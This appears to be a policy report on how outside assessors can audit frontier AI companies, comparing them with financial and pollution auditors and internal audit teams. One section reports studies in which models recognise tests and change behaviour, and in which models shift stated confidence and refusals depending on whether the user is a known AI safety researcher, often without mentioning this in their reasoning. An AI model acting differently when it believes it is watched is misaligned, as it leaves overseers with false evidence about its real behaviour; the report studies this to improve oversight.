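### When the sample does not represent ordinary use

All these formulas assume that the assessor recognises a failure when it appears. If the assessor, or the AI that reads transcripts for it, notices only half of the failures, the sample has to double to 6/p. The formulas also assume that runs are independent. When many agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, thousands of runs may amount to one event, and a sample of 30,000 runs then contains much less information than 30,000 independent runs would.

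The assumption that assessors find hardest to meet is that their test runs resemble other people's use of the model. A study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of whether models admit to being AI illustrates the problem. The researchers put questions written by people to 17 text models and six speech models. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. The study also found that only 31% of people ask directly in an ambiguous situation, and that people's questions are far more varied than machine-written ones. An assessor who asks one question 30,000 times therefore gets almost no evidence about how a model answers the others.

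Models can also recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and that this could affect its behaviour. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research examined 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations (The Decoder, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it fails in ordinary use.

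In August 2026 Transluce, one of the four assessors now working with OpenAI, published evidence that who is asking matters too. For *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can show the model the user's email address. They made up working environments for 280 users in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Under each identity, they asked Claude to do the same tasks, which were to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

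The average differences were small. With famous AI people, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10, and it refused borderline requests about as often. But some individuals made a much larger difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, stated confidence fell by 5 percentage points and Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With Emily Bender, Claude was 14 percentage points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. AI safety researchers were only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

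The effect extended beyond Claude. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 stated lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16. The effect is also becoming harder to detect from the models' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. An assessor who reads the newer models' reasoning for signs that they have recognised the user would therefore usually find none.

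Zhong and colleagues call the behaviour they saw "not obviously harmful", and nobody tested whether models hide dangerous abilities from assessors. But the people whose names changed the behaviour most are the kind of people who carry out outside assessments. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs for ordinary users but in only 1 of 100,000 when the user is a well-known safety researcher. If the researcher does 30,000 runs under their own name, the chance of seeing the failure is about 26%, compared with 95% for an ordinary user. Doing ten times as many runs would raise the researcher's chance to 95%, but so would using an ordinary customer's account, which costs much less.

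Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, concludes that assessors should sample a model's behaviour when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Assessors could do this with real customers' runs, if the company allowed access to them and somebody protected the customers' privacy. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, is not convinced by random sampling, because it does not let people anticipate new problems. He is right that past runs are weak evidence about a model that nobody has used yet. But Chiodo's method is better for finding out how often a known failure occurs in practice, which can be estimated with the formulas above. An assessor who wants to anticipate new problems and measure known ones needs both deliberate tests and a random sample, which together take more capacity than either alone.

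### An experiment on 473 factories

Sampling theory covers only the chance of finding a problem. The best experimental evidence on reporting comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year experiment on pollution audits conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor since 1996. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules were quite strict on paper. Each four-person team needed members with suitable degrees, could audit at most 15 factories a year, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees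 to do properly at a textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
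- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more, on a scale from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of these factories too, to compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution from their chimneys and pipes.

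Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their particle readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80% and the average gap between reported and true pollution by nearly 70%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at factories that paid them directly. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors signing up. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

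The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator being much more likely to punish extreme violations. It issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in less than 10% of cases when a factory was slightly above the limit, but in over 70% when a factory was at more than ten times the limit.

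The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed. The package also changed auditors' capacity and independence at the same time. The higher fee paid for measurements that auditors may have been skipping, while random assignment and central payment stopped factories from dismissing auditors for unwelcome results. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but auditors did not receive it at random. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers and auditors might eventually have colluded.

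For AI assessors, the result is most relevant to compliance audits, which check things like whether staff ran a promised test or completed a checklist. A second person who repeats part of that work should get the same answer. In the earlier example of 300 checklist cases at 20 minutes each, a 20% back-check would mean repeating 60 cases. That would take 20 hours, which is little work for catching an auditor who never opened the files.

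An assessment of how dangerous a model is would be harder to back-check. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same equipment, and the law set the limit. Two honest teams testing a model's hacking skills might disagree because one had better tools or spent more on computing. Unless they agreed on the method beforehand, nobody could tell whether a discrepancy came from dishonesty or from a difference in testing. A back-check would also require a second team of scarce specialists, with access as good as the first team's.

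Random assignment has a similar problem because few assessors have a record of working inside frontier AI companies, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A central body could still choose among those few at random, but the company would know roughly whom to expect. Some existing proposals would pay AI auditors from a central fund, and an assessor that takes no money from AI companies already has some of the benefit of that arrangement. But a company that can choose its assessor and end the arrangement still has the power that factories lost in the experiment.

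### Bias without a financial motive

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their figures were false. Other auditors may be biased without noticing it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found this in three experiments.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from a Big Four firm read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Nothing else differed between the groups, and nobody's pay depended on the answers. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. Their own figures for the items also tended to favour the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

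An effect of eight percentage points is not huge, but the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. If imagining a client moved their judgement under those conditions, a real client might well move it further. But a bad opinion in a real audit can lead to a lawsuit, a risk the participants did not face.

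The other two experiments put members of the public in groups of four. One person wanted to buy a company, another wanted to sell it, and each had an agent to advise them. The agents first gave public advice, then wrote a private estimate of the company's value. Only the experimenter would see this estimate, and the agents could earn an extra $3 if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on, so they no longer had any reason to favour their side.

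The agents still favoured their clients. In the first of the two experiments, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The size of the gap did not depend significantly on whether agents received a flat fee, a share of their client's gains or a chance of future business. The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

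The last experiment varied how well agents and clients knew each other. Some pairs never met, some sat side by side, and some chatted for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. All the agents received a flat $9. The sellers' agents again gave higher estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but meeting or chatting with the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, though this could have been chance.

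Each of these experiments had only 56 agents split among six conditions, so a moderate effect of pay or friendship could easily have gone undetected. The agents also began by helping one side, which is not an assessor's job. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that taking a side biases people even without a financial reason, but weak evidence that money and friendship do not matter.

Refusing a fee therefore does not guarantee an AI assessor's independence. An assessor whose main task is to help a company improve its models may come to see problems the way the company does, even if a charity funds all its work. Moore and colleagues argue that heavier penalties for fraud would not help much with this kind of bias, because people cannot correct a bias when they do not realise how large it is.

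Embedding assessors in companies could make the problem worse, because they may spend months among the people whose work they judge. Chiodo told Krywko that assessors who get a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks will find that the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The laboratory experiments tested only a few minutes of conversation, so they neither confirm nor refute these claims.

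The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think that better incentives can work, because the same audit firms reported much more truthfully once the rules changed. But a pollution reading leaves much less room for interpretation than the value of a company. Back-checks and independent payment would probably help when an AI assessor is confirming that a test took place, since that task is similar to the one in Gujarat. Deciding whether a model's behaviour was a harmless oddity or an early sign of something serious is more like valuing a company, and an assessor may sincerely reach the conclusion that suits its own interests.

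One remedy would be to have assessors form their own view before they read the company's. Moore and colleagues tried something like this with the Big Four auditors. Half worked out their own accounting before deciding whether to approve the company's, and half afterwards, but the order did not significantly change how often they approved it. A stronger version would keep the company's answer from assessors until they had committed to their own in writing, but this is difficult for a team that works in the company's offices and depends on its staff for explanations.

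## Studies of financial auditors at very large companies

There is far more evidence on whether financial auditors keep up with the companies they check than on whether AI assessors do. Listed American companies publish their accounts, auditor's opinion and auditor's fee every year, so researchers can compare thousands of audits. But researchers cannot see the audit work itself and have to infer its quality from what becomes public afterwards.

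### How researchers grade an audit from outside

A restatement is a company's public correction of accounts that its auditor had already approved. Francis, Michas and Yu (2013), in *Office size of big 4 auditors and client restatements*, regard it as more direct evidence of a poor audit than the usual measures, because it means the auditor let the company misapply the accounting rules. But a restatement happens only if someone discovers the error, so an auditor can have no restatements among its clients because their errors stayed hidden. A company that regulators watch closely may also restate more often than a less closely watched one with worse accounts.

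Abnormal accruals are available for nearly every company but are much murkier. An accrual is a part of profit that does not match cash received or paid in the same year, such as a December sale for which the customer pays in February. Managers have to estimate many accruals, so this is an easy place to flatter the results. Researchers therefore predict what a company's accruals ought to be, usually with a version of a model that Jennifer Jones published in 1991:

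accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in revenue ÷ assets) + c × (property and equipment ÷ assets) + residual

"Assets" here means the previous year's total assets, and researchers estimate a, b and c separately for each industry. The residual is the abnormal accrual. A large residual, positive or negative, suggests that the auditor gave the company a lot of freedom.

The model is not very good at telling normal accruals from abnormal ones. Among the 4,952 companies that Reynolds and Francis studied, accruals averaged 9.8% of assets in absolute value, and abnormal accruals averaged 8.7%. Managers are unlikely to have been manipulating almost all of their accruals, so the model probably misses many legitimate reasons for them, such as an unusual contract or a change of business.

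Other studies count going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns of substantial doubt that the company can survive another year. Clients hate these warnings and are more likely to change auditor after one, so giving them is a sign of independence. But an auditor who warned every struggling client would appear independent by this measure while being of little use to investors. The measure is also almost irrelevant to very large companies, which seldom come close to failing. Reynolds and Francis looked for warnings among companies with losses or negative cash flow, whose sales averaged $38 million.

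The remaining measure comes from inspectors who see the audit work itself. Each year the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States, reviews selected audit files and looks for opinions that the auditor gave without enough evidence. Its inspectors found such deficiencies in 20% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2024, down from 26% in 2023. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so these rates don't represent all audits. A company's accounts can also be correct even if its auditor gathered too little evidence to confirm it.

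None of these measures separates DeAngelo's two probabilities, that an auditor finds a problem and that it reports the problem. A restatement looks the same whether the auditor missed the error or found it and kept quiet. To separate the two, researchers compare situations in which one probability should change more than the other. For example, an overworked office should find fewer problems, while an office that depends on one client should be less likely to report the problems it finds.

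### Why fees grow more slowly than companies

The audit fee is the nearest thing to a public measure of how much auditing a company gets. Most research on fees descends from a model that Dan Simunic published in 1980, in which a competitive fee covers the cost of the work and the risk of having to pay for a mistake:

fee = c × q + D × θ

Here c is the cost of an hour of audit work, q is the number of hours, D is the losses that people who relied on the accounts could suffer, and θ is the chance that the auditor has to bear them. An auditor that works 1,000 hours at $200 an hour and has a 1% chance of paying out $10 million needs to charge $200,000 for the work and $100,000 for the expected payout, or $300,000 in total. If it works only 500 hours and the chance rises to 2%, the total is the same. The same fee can therefore cover a thorough audit or a hasty one with a larger allowance for lawsuits.

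The fees that clients actually pay are a similarly ambiguous sign of audit quality. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, studied unusually high fees and found that clients tended to get better audits when their auditor charged everyone more, but not when they paid more than their own auditor's usual rate.

*Audit Fees* (Hay, Knechel and Wong, 2006) combined the results of 147 regressions from earlier research and found that client size typically explains about 70% of the variation in fees. Many other factors also had consistent effects, but some that sound important did not. For example, whether the client had made a loss mattered only in some periods or countries.

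*Economies of Scale in the Audit Market* (Albrecht, Miller and Murphy, 2022) estimates how audit fees rise with client size. Across 26,765 yearly audits by the Big Four between 2002 and 2018, the logarithm of the fee rose by 0.481 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the client's assets, which means the fee grew roughly with the square root of the client's assets.

| If assets are larger by a factor of | The fee is larger by a factor of | Fee per dollar of assets, compared with before |
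|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 3% |

Part of the explanation is that a large company's audit repeats the same procedures. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of money that customers owe, which an audit firm checks by the same standard process however many balances there are. Planning costs do not grow in proportion to the company's size, and large companies often have stronger internal controls that an auditor can rely on.

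Materiality probably matters even more. Financial auditors look only for errors large enough to influence an investor. A common starting point for this threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, so it grows with the company. To rule out total errors above k in transactions worth N, an auditor needs to sample about 3N/k items. A business with $10 billion of transactions and a $50 million threshold therefore needs a sample of 600 items (3 × 10,000 ÷ 50, in millions of dollars). A business 100 times as large, with $1 trillion of transactions and a $5 billion threshold, needs the same number.

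Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a good test of the square-root rule because it is so much larger than average. The typical company in the data of Albrecht and colleagues had about $700 million of assets and paid about $1.1 million for its audit. Alphabet had about $450 billion of assets at the end of 2024, some 640 times as much. If fees rose in proportion to size, its audit would have cost around $690 million. The rule predicts about $24 million. Alphabet actually paid EY $31.1 million for 2024, according to its proxy statement (Alphabet 2026).

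The close match is partly luck, since the estimate pools 17 years of fees and ignores everything else about Alphabet. The rule also holds complexity constant, because the regression has separate terms for the number of business segments and for foreign operations. A company that grows usually acquires more of both, so a sprawling company would probably pay more than the rule predicts.

Alphabet's audit fee rose 22% in 2025, to $37.9 million, while its revenue grew about 15%, so audit fees do not always lag behind revenue. The fee was still less than 0.01% of Alphabet's revenue of about $403 billion. *Audit Fee Econometrical Models* reports that audit fees across the American market were 0.08% of revenue in 1975 and 0.1% in 2001, which is about ten times Alphabet's share.

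At an average of $250 an hour, $37.9 million pays for about 150,000 hours, or 76 people working full-time. Alphabet had about 190,820 employees at the end of 2025, which makes one auditor for every 2,500 employees. At $150 an hour, it would be one for every 1,500. METR's team at Anthropic is larger relative to the company than either estimate, with one person for about every 880 employees.

This comparison is a reason for caution about judging a small outside team inadequate on headcount alone. But EY has advantages that METR lacks. Alphabet's accounts follow rules that others wrote, its systems are designed partly to produce records for auditors, and its own staff have tested many of the controls before EY arrives. EY can also ignore errors that would be large at a smaller company. Five per cent of Alphabet's net income for 2025 is $6.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue that year.

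### Larger offices, growing offices and busy ones

When a global accounting firm audits a company, a partner in one city signs the opinion, and most of the staff come from that partner's office. That office's resources are therefore probably a better guide to audit capacity than the firm's worldwide headcount.

Jere Francis and Michael Yu tested this in 2009 with 6,568 company-years from 2003 to 2005, covering 285 Big Four offices. Larger offices were more likely to issue going-concern warnings, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing their profits. Yu's thesis, *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, suggests this is because a larger office has more people who have seen similar problems and depends less on any one client. The work with Michas repeated the test with restatements, the more direct measure, and larger Big Four offices again did better.

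Francis and Yu added that they were not calling audits by smaller offices unacceptably poor. Their comparison also has a weakness, because companies are not randomly assigned to offices. A company in New York and one in a small city differ in more than the size of the nearest EY office, and statistical controls can only adjust for measured differences.

*Audit Office Size, Audit Quality and Audit Pricing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2010) found that larger audit offices did better work and charged more. Higher fees can pay for more hours, so some of the advantage may come from the time spent on each client. Even so, 50 specialists in one place may be more effective than 50 scattered among ten teams that never consult one another, which is a reason to build up a few large AI assessors.

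Expanding an audit office quickly may create problems. *Growing Pains* (Bills, Swanquist and Whited, 2016) examined 17,062 company-years from 2005 to 2010 and found larger abnormal accruals among clients of offices whose volume of audit work had risen over the past year than among clients of other offices. The researchers had predicted this, arguing that sudden growth temporarily strains an office's resources. New clients arrive at once, while new staff take time to hire and longer to become useful.

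To keep pace with AI companies, their assessors would have to grow far faster than any ordinary accounting office. If METR had grown as fast as Anthropic over the past 21 months, 82% of its staff would have joined during that time, even if nobody had left. Accounting firms can recruit people with professional qualifications and assign them familiar procedures, while new staff at an AI assessor may have to help develop the tests they use.

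Timing, like growth, can strain an audit office. About two-thirds of listed American companies have long ended their financial year on 31 December, which gives their auditors a very heavy workload in the first quarter. *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (López and Peters, 2012) compared these companies with others in 8,384 company-years from 2006 to 2009. The December companies had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or just beat certain profit targets, a common sign that someone has adjusted the figures. Both patterns were stronger when more of the auditor's clients had the same year-end.

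The likely mechanism is that tired audit teams tend to cut tests short to meet filing deadlines, because everyone notices a missed deadline and hardly anyone finds out about a shortened test.

However, *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* followed companies that moved their year-end into or out of the busy period and found a different result. Those that moved to a quieter time paid lower fees and needed less work from their auditors, but the quality of their audits did not change. This comparison is in one way fairer because it measures each company against itself, whereas companies with December year-ends may differ from other companies in ways unrelated to the busy season. But companies rarely change their year-end, and those that do may be unusual. It is therefore plausible that busy seasons harm audits, but the evidence is weaker than López and Peters's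 results alone suggest.

### When one client is a large part of an office's income

An individual office can also have a client that is too important to offend. Reynolds and Francis studied whether the fear of losing a large client affects auditors more than the fear of a scandal does. They identified which of 499 offices had audited the 1996 accounts of each of 6,747 American companies. The offices had between one and 139 listed clients each.

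Auditors were slightly stricter with clients that made up a larger share of their office's business. Among the 2,439 companies in financial trouble, 9.2% received a going-concern warning. A client whose share was ten percentage points higher had about 13% higher odds of receiving one, which would raise that 9.2% to a little over 10%. This result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. In the broader sample, the same ten-point difference was associated with abnormal accruals that were smaller by about 4% of their average size, a small but clearly statistically significant difference.

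The relation with warnings disappeared when the researchers measured each client's share of the whole firm's revenue. That makes sense, because even the largest clients account for a tiny share. Alphabet paid EY $68.7 million for all services in 2025, little more than 0.1% of EY's worldwide revenue. Outsiders cannot tell how much that money matters to the partners who sign Alphabet's audit.

Reynolds and Francis attribute the extra strictness to concerns about reputation and lawsuits. They calculate that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company as large as General Motors would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any of the five biggest accounting firms. A partner might well prefer losing the client to risking such a claim.

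There are good reasons to be cautious about the finding. Companies did not yet have to disclose audit fees, so Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from its sales. They divided the logarithm of the client's sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients, which shrinks large differences. If an office had two clients, with sales of $10 billion and $10 million, the larger would have 99.9% of the sales and, if fees follow the rule for assets, would pay about 97% of the fees. Its share on the researchers' measure would be only 64%. The most extreme cases of dependence therefore look fairly moderate in the data.

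Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, when it was proposing to ban auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. He wrote that he had found no evidence that dependence on fees made auditors lenient. None of this makes the statistics wrong, and the paper openly describes both incentives.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If offices are strict with 99 dominant clients and disastrously lenient with the hundredth, a regression will still show that they are strict on average. Choi and colleagues quote a later remark by Francis that Enron accounted for less than 2% of Arthur Andersen's national revenue from listed clients but more than 35% of its Houston office's.

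Later research has mostly agreed with the average result. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Chan Li that also found more conservative reporting for relatively large clients. The result may depend on how a firm pays its partners. In a 1994 experiment by Gregory Trompeter, partners were less likely to insist on corrections that would lower a client's profit if their own pay depended on the local office's earnings rather than the whole firm's. *Going-Concern Opinions (2000)* tested for the same effect in real warnings to struggling companies and found no direct effect, although pay plans and client size did interact.

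Larger offices probably do better more because their staff know more and can call on more help than because they depend less on each client's fees. A client of a given size does make up a smaller share of a large office's fees, but if dependence on fees were the main problem, Reynolds and Francis should have found leniency towards dominant clients, and they found slight strictness. Their results and those on office size come from different years and imperfect measures, but together they suggest that limited capacity is the more common problem in large accounting firms.

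Consulting gives an auditor more to lose by displeasing a client. Alphabet paid EY $68.7 million in 2025, only 55% of it for auditing the accounts. Another $9.5 million was for related checks, mostly on information systems, $1.9 million was for tax work, and $19.4 million was for other permitted services. Anyone judging whether EY would risk displeasing Alphabet would need to consider the total, not just the audit fee. Alphabet's audit committee, which consists of independent directors, must approve all of EY's work in advance, although a permitted service costing up to $500,000 counts as already approved.

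### Whether the Big Four do better work at all

Clients of the largest audit firms have smaller abnormal accruals and fewer signs of trouble, and accounting researchers long accepted that these firms do the best audits. But large, stable companies tend to hire large auditors, and such companies probably keep better accounts whoever audits them.

Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Ping Zhang tried to remove this difference in 2011. They used each company's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to hire a Big Four firm, then paired each Big Four client with a smaller firm's client that had nearly the same likelihood, a method called propensity-score matching. They found no significant difference between the matched companies in abnormal accruals, the return that investors demanded or the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. The Big Four's apparent advantage seemed to come from differences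 in the companies they audited.

Mark DeFond, David Erkens and Jieying Zhang replied in 2017 that the result depended on how companies were matched. A researcher has to decide how close a match must be, whether one company can be the match for several others, and which characteristics to include and in what form. Each choice is defensible, and the choices can be combined in a huge number of ways. DeFond and colleagues ran random combinations instead of picking one. Most of the combinations that properly balanced the two groups showed better audits by the largest firms on most of the measures tested.

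On the evidence alone, I think that position is stronger, because a result that holds under most reasonable designs is better evidence than a result from one.

The advantage is still modest, and neither side has much evidence about the largest companies. Matching works only where larger and smaller audit firms have similar clients. Almost no company of Alphabet's size uses a smaller firm, so careful matching excludes companies that large.

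Estimates of how an office's client base affects its fees are just as sensitive to method. Albrecht and colleagues tested whether Big Four offices with more clients in an industry charge less. Fees fell as the client base grew (a coefficient of −0.247) when they controlled for city size and for whether the office was the industry's leading auditor in that city. Fees rose slightly (+0.068) without those two controls. Client base, city size and industry leadership partly measure the same thing, so adding or dropping one can reverse the result.

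The dispute is a reason for AI companies not to assume that a famous accounting firm will do good work. If the benefit of hiring a Big Four firm is hard to detect in financial auditing, even with decades of data, it can't be assumed in AI, where most of these firms' staff have no experience.

### Why the largest companies can choose among so few auditors

By 2002 the Big Four audited 78% of American public companies, which made 99% of all public company sales, according to Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, 88% of companies said they would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. The GAO listed technical expertise, capital, global reach and reputation among the things smaller firms lacked. These shortages reinforce one another. A firm can only gain experience of auditing giant companies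 by having them as clients, but they will not hire a firm without that experience.

The GAO returned to the subject in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). It surveyed a random sample of 595 companies in summer 2007 and received 406 usable responses. Most small companies were satisfied with their options. Among large companies, however, 82% thought they had three or fewer auditors to choose from and about 60% thought there was too little competition, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008). The GAO nevertheless concluded that concentration posed no immediate threat to competitive fees.

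A company choosing among four audit firms can easily end up with three or fewer options. If it wants to replace its auditor, it has already ruled one out. If another firm designs its financial systems, independence rules may prevent that firm from auditing them, and the company may not want to share its plans with a third that audits its main competitor. The fourth firm then knows that it has no competition for the work.

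The pattern continues in technology. EY audits Meta as well as Alphabet, and PwC audits Nvidia. If the signatories of the White House accord also hired the Big Four for safety audits, PwC's, Deloitte's and KPMG's commercial ties with Anthropic would soon create conflicts of interest.

Evidence suggests that an audit firm doesn't have to be very large to be efficient, which weakens one argument for concentration. Albrecht and colleagues measured how the average fee per million dollars of client assets changed as an office took on more listed clients. The average stopped falling at around ten clients in a city for Big Four offices and around five for smaller firms. Fees are only a proxy for costs, and small firms mostly have small clients, but most of the savings still seem to come with the first few clients. An AI assessor with five clients may therefore spread the cost of its tools and training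 quite well, so there is no obvious need to let the field shrink to four firms.

### What carries over to safety audits

The square-root rule for fees works in accounting largely because a larger company can make larger errors before they matter to investors. It should not be applied to safety, because an AI company's growth does not make it any more acceptable for its model to help someone build a weapon. Checks on such dangers have to keep up with use of the model. The rule remains reasonable for routine procedures.

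The findings on growth and workload probably apply best to AI assessments, since they concern people under pressure rather than the details of accounting. All six signatories have the same deadline for hiring an auditor, and competing companies often release models within weeks of one another, so an assessor with several clients could easily have a busy season like that of financial auditors. The companies could agree to stagger the assessments with little inconvenience.

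The reassuring result on important clients applies much less well to AI assessors. Accounting firms risk lawsuits and scandals, but an AI assessor that overlooks a danger may face neither, particularly if its report is confidential or too hedged to be proved wrong. Without a similar threat, there is little reason to expect AI assessors to be as strict.

Researchers will also struggle to find out how well safety auditors are doing. A company can restate its accounts only because they made a definite claim under rules that already existed. A claim like "The safeguards are adequate" can hardly ever be shown to be false in this way, but a specific one like "No agent reached an outside system between 1 July and 30 September" can. If assessors endorsed specific, dated claims and companies had to publish corrections, researchers could start to build a record of assessors' errors.

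If six AI companies each had one audit a year, it would take almost 1,100 years to produce as many observations as Francis and Yu had. With ten audits each a year, it would still take more than a century. Statistical studies like those in accounting will therefore not identify good AI assessors in time to be useful.

Planting known faults could show much sooner how well an assessor finds problems. Suppose a company hides 20 faults in its logs and controls, and an assessor finds 16. The assessor's estimated success rate is 80%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the assessor finds 80 of 100 faults, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. If neither the assessor nor the managers it deals with know which faults are planted, the exercise also tests whether the assessor reports what it finds. Someone independent would have to choose the faults,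 because the company could choose ones that are easy to find.

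## Studies of internal audit and risk functions, and how AI companies organise theirs

Internal audit departments could save outsiders work, but outsiders usually know little about them. Financial auditors' fees are public, but the size of internal audit departments is mostly private, so researchers depend on surveys of the people who run them, usually called chief audit executives.

### What determines the size of an internal audit team

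Carcello, Hermanson and Raghunandan (2005), in *Factors Associated with U.S. Public Companies' Investment in Internal Auditing*, combined such a survey with public data on 217 mid-sized American companies. Internal audit budgets were larger at larger companies and at those with more debt, more inventory or stronger cash flow. Financial, service and utility companies spent more than others. Companies that outsourced more of their internal audit work spent less in total.

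Budgets were also larger where the board's audit committee reviewed them. Directors may protect these budgets from managers who would prefer less scrutiny, or companies that take auditing seriously may both spend more on it and have the committee review the budget. Either way, it matters who sets the budget of the internal teams that the White House accord requires.

The best guide to current staffing is the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey of chief audit executives in late 2025. The table gives the average number of internal auditors in full-time equivalents, including outsourced work.

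| Employees in the organisation | Internal auditors, listed companies outside finance | Internal auditors, financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or fewer | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 13.8 | 51.0 |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 23.6 | 104.6 |
| Over 50,000 | 81.7 | 320.0 |

With about 5,300 employees, Anthropic falls just inside the second row. It would have about 14 internal auditors (one for every 380 employees) by the standard of ordinary listed companies, or about 51 (one for every 100) by that of financial services. These figures are rough because only 97 financial organisations answered across all four sizes, and most companies in the second row are probably larger than Anthropic.

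The figure for financial companies is the more sensible starting point for an AI company, because a bank's failure, like an AI company's, can do great harm to people who never dealt with it. But most internal audit work has little to do with model safety. Listed companies outside finance plan to spend 34% of their audit effort on financial reporting and 16% on cybersecurity and other information technology. If Anthropic had 14 internal auditors who divided their time this way, only about two would work on computer systems of any kind.

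Internal audit also grows more slowly than sales. According to The IIA's *Internal Audit Is an Affordable, High-Value Investor Protection*, the median American listed company with $1 billion in annual sales has six internal auditors and a budget of $1.3 million. At $10 billion, the median company has 11 auditors and a budget of $1.8 million, which is less than 40% more money for ten times the sales. The IIA presents this as evidence that internal audit is affordable, but it could equally mean that large companies have too little internal audit.

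An internal audit team that matches the industry average may still be too small for its job. In the Pulse survey, 30% of chief audit executives said their funding was insufficient for their responsibilities, up from 22% a year earlier, and 18% had lost staff. The staff losses are stronger evidence than the complaints about funding, because people who run departments often want more money.

### Whether better internal audit goes with less trouble

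*Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) compared the quality of companies' internal audit with signs that managers had adjusted reported profits, using data that earlier researchers did not have. Companies with better internal audit had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Abnormal accruals are a poor measure of manipulation, as the studies of outside auditors showed, so it is useful that the forecast results agree with them.

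Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, studied executive misconduct at 617 companies between 2000 and 2009, a total of 1,398 company-years. He scored each internal audit department on its size, its staff's experience, certifications and training, whether it reported to the audit committee, and whether the company used it to train future managers. He defined misconduct as a credible allegation that executives had intentionally broken the law, such as by fraud or bribery, and identified cases from government enforcement actions and settled investor lawsuits.

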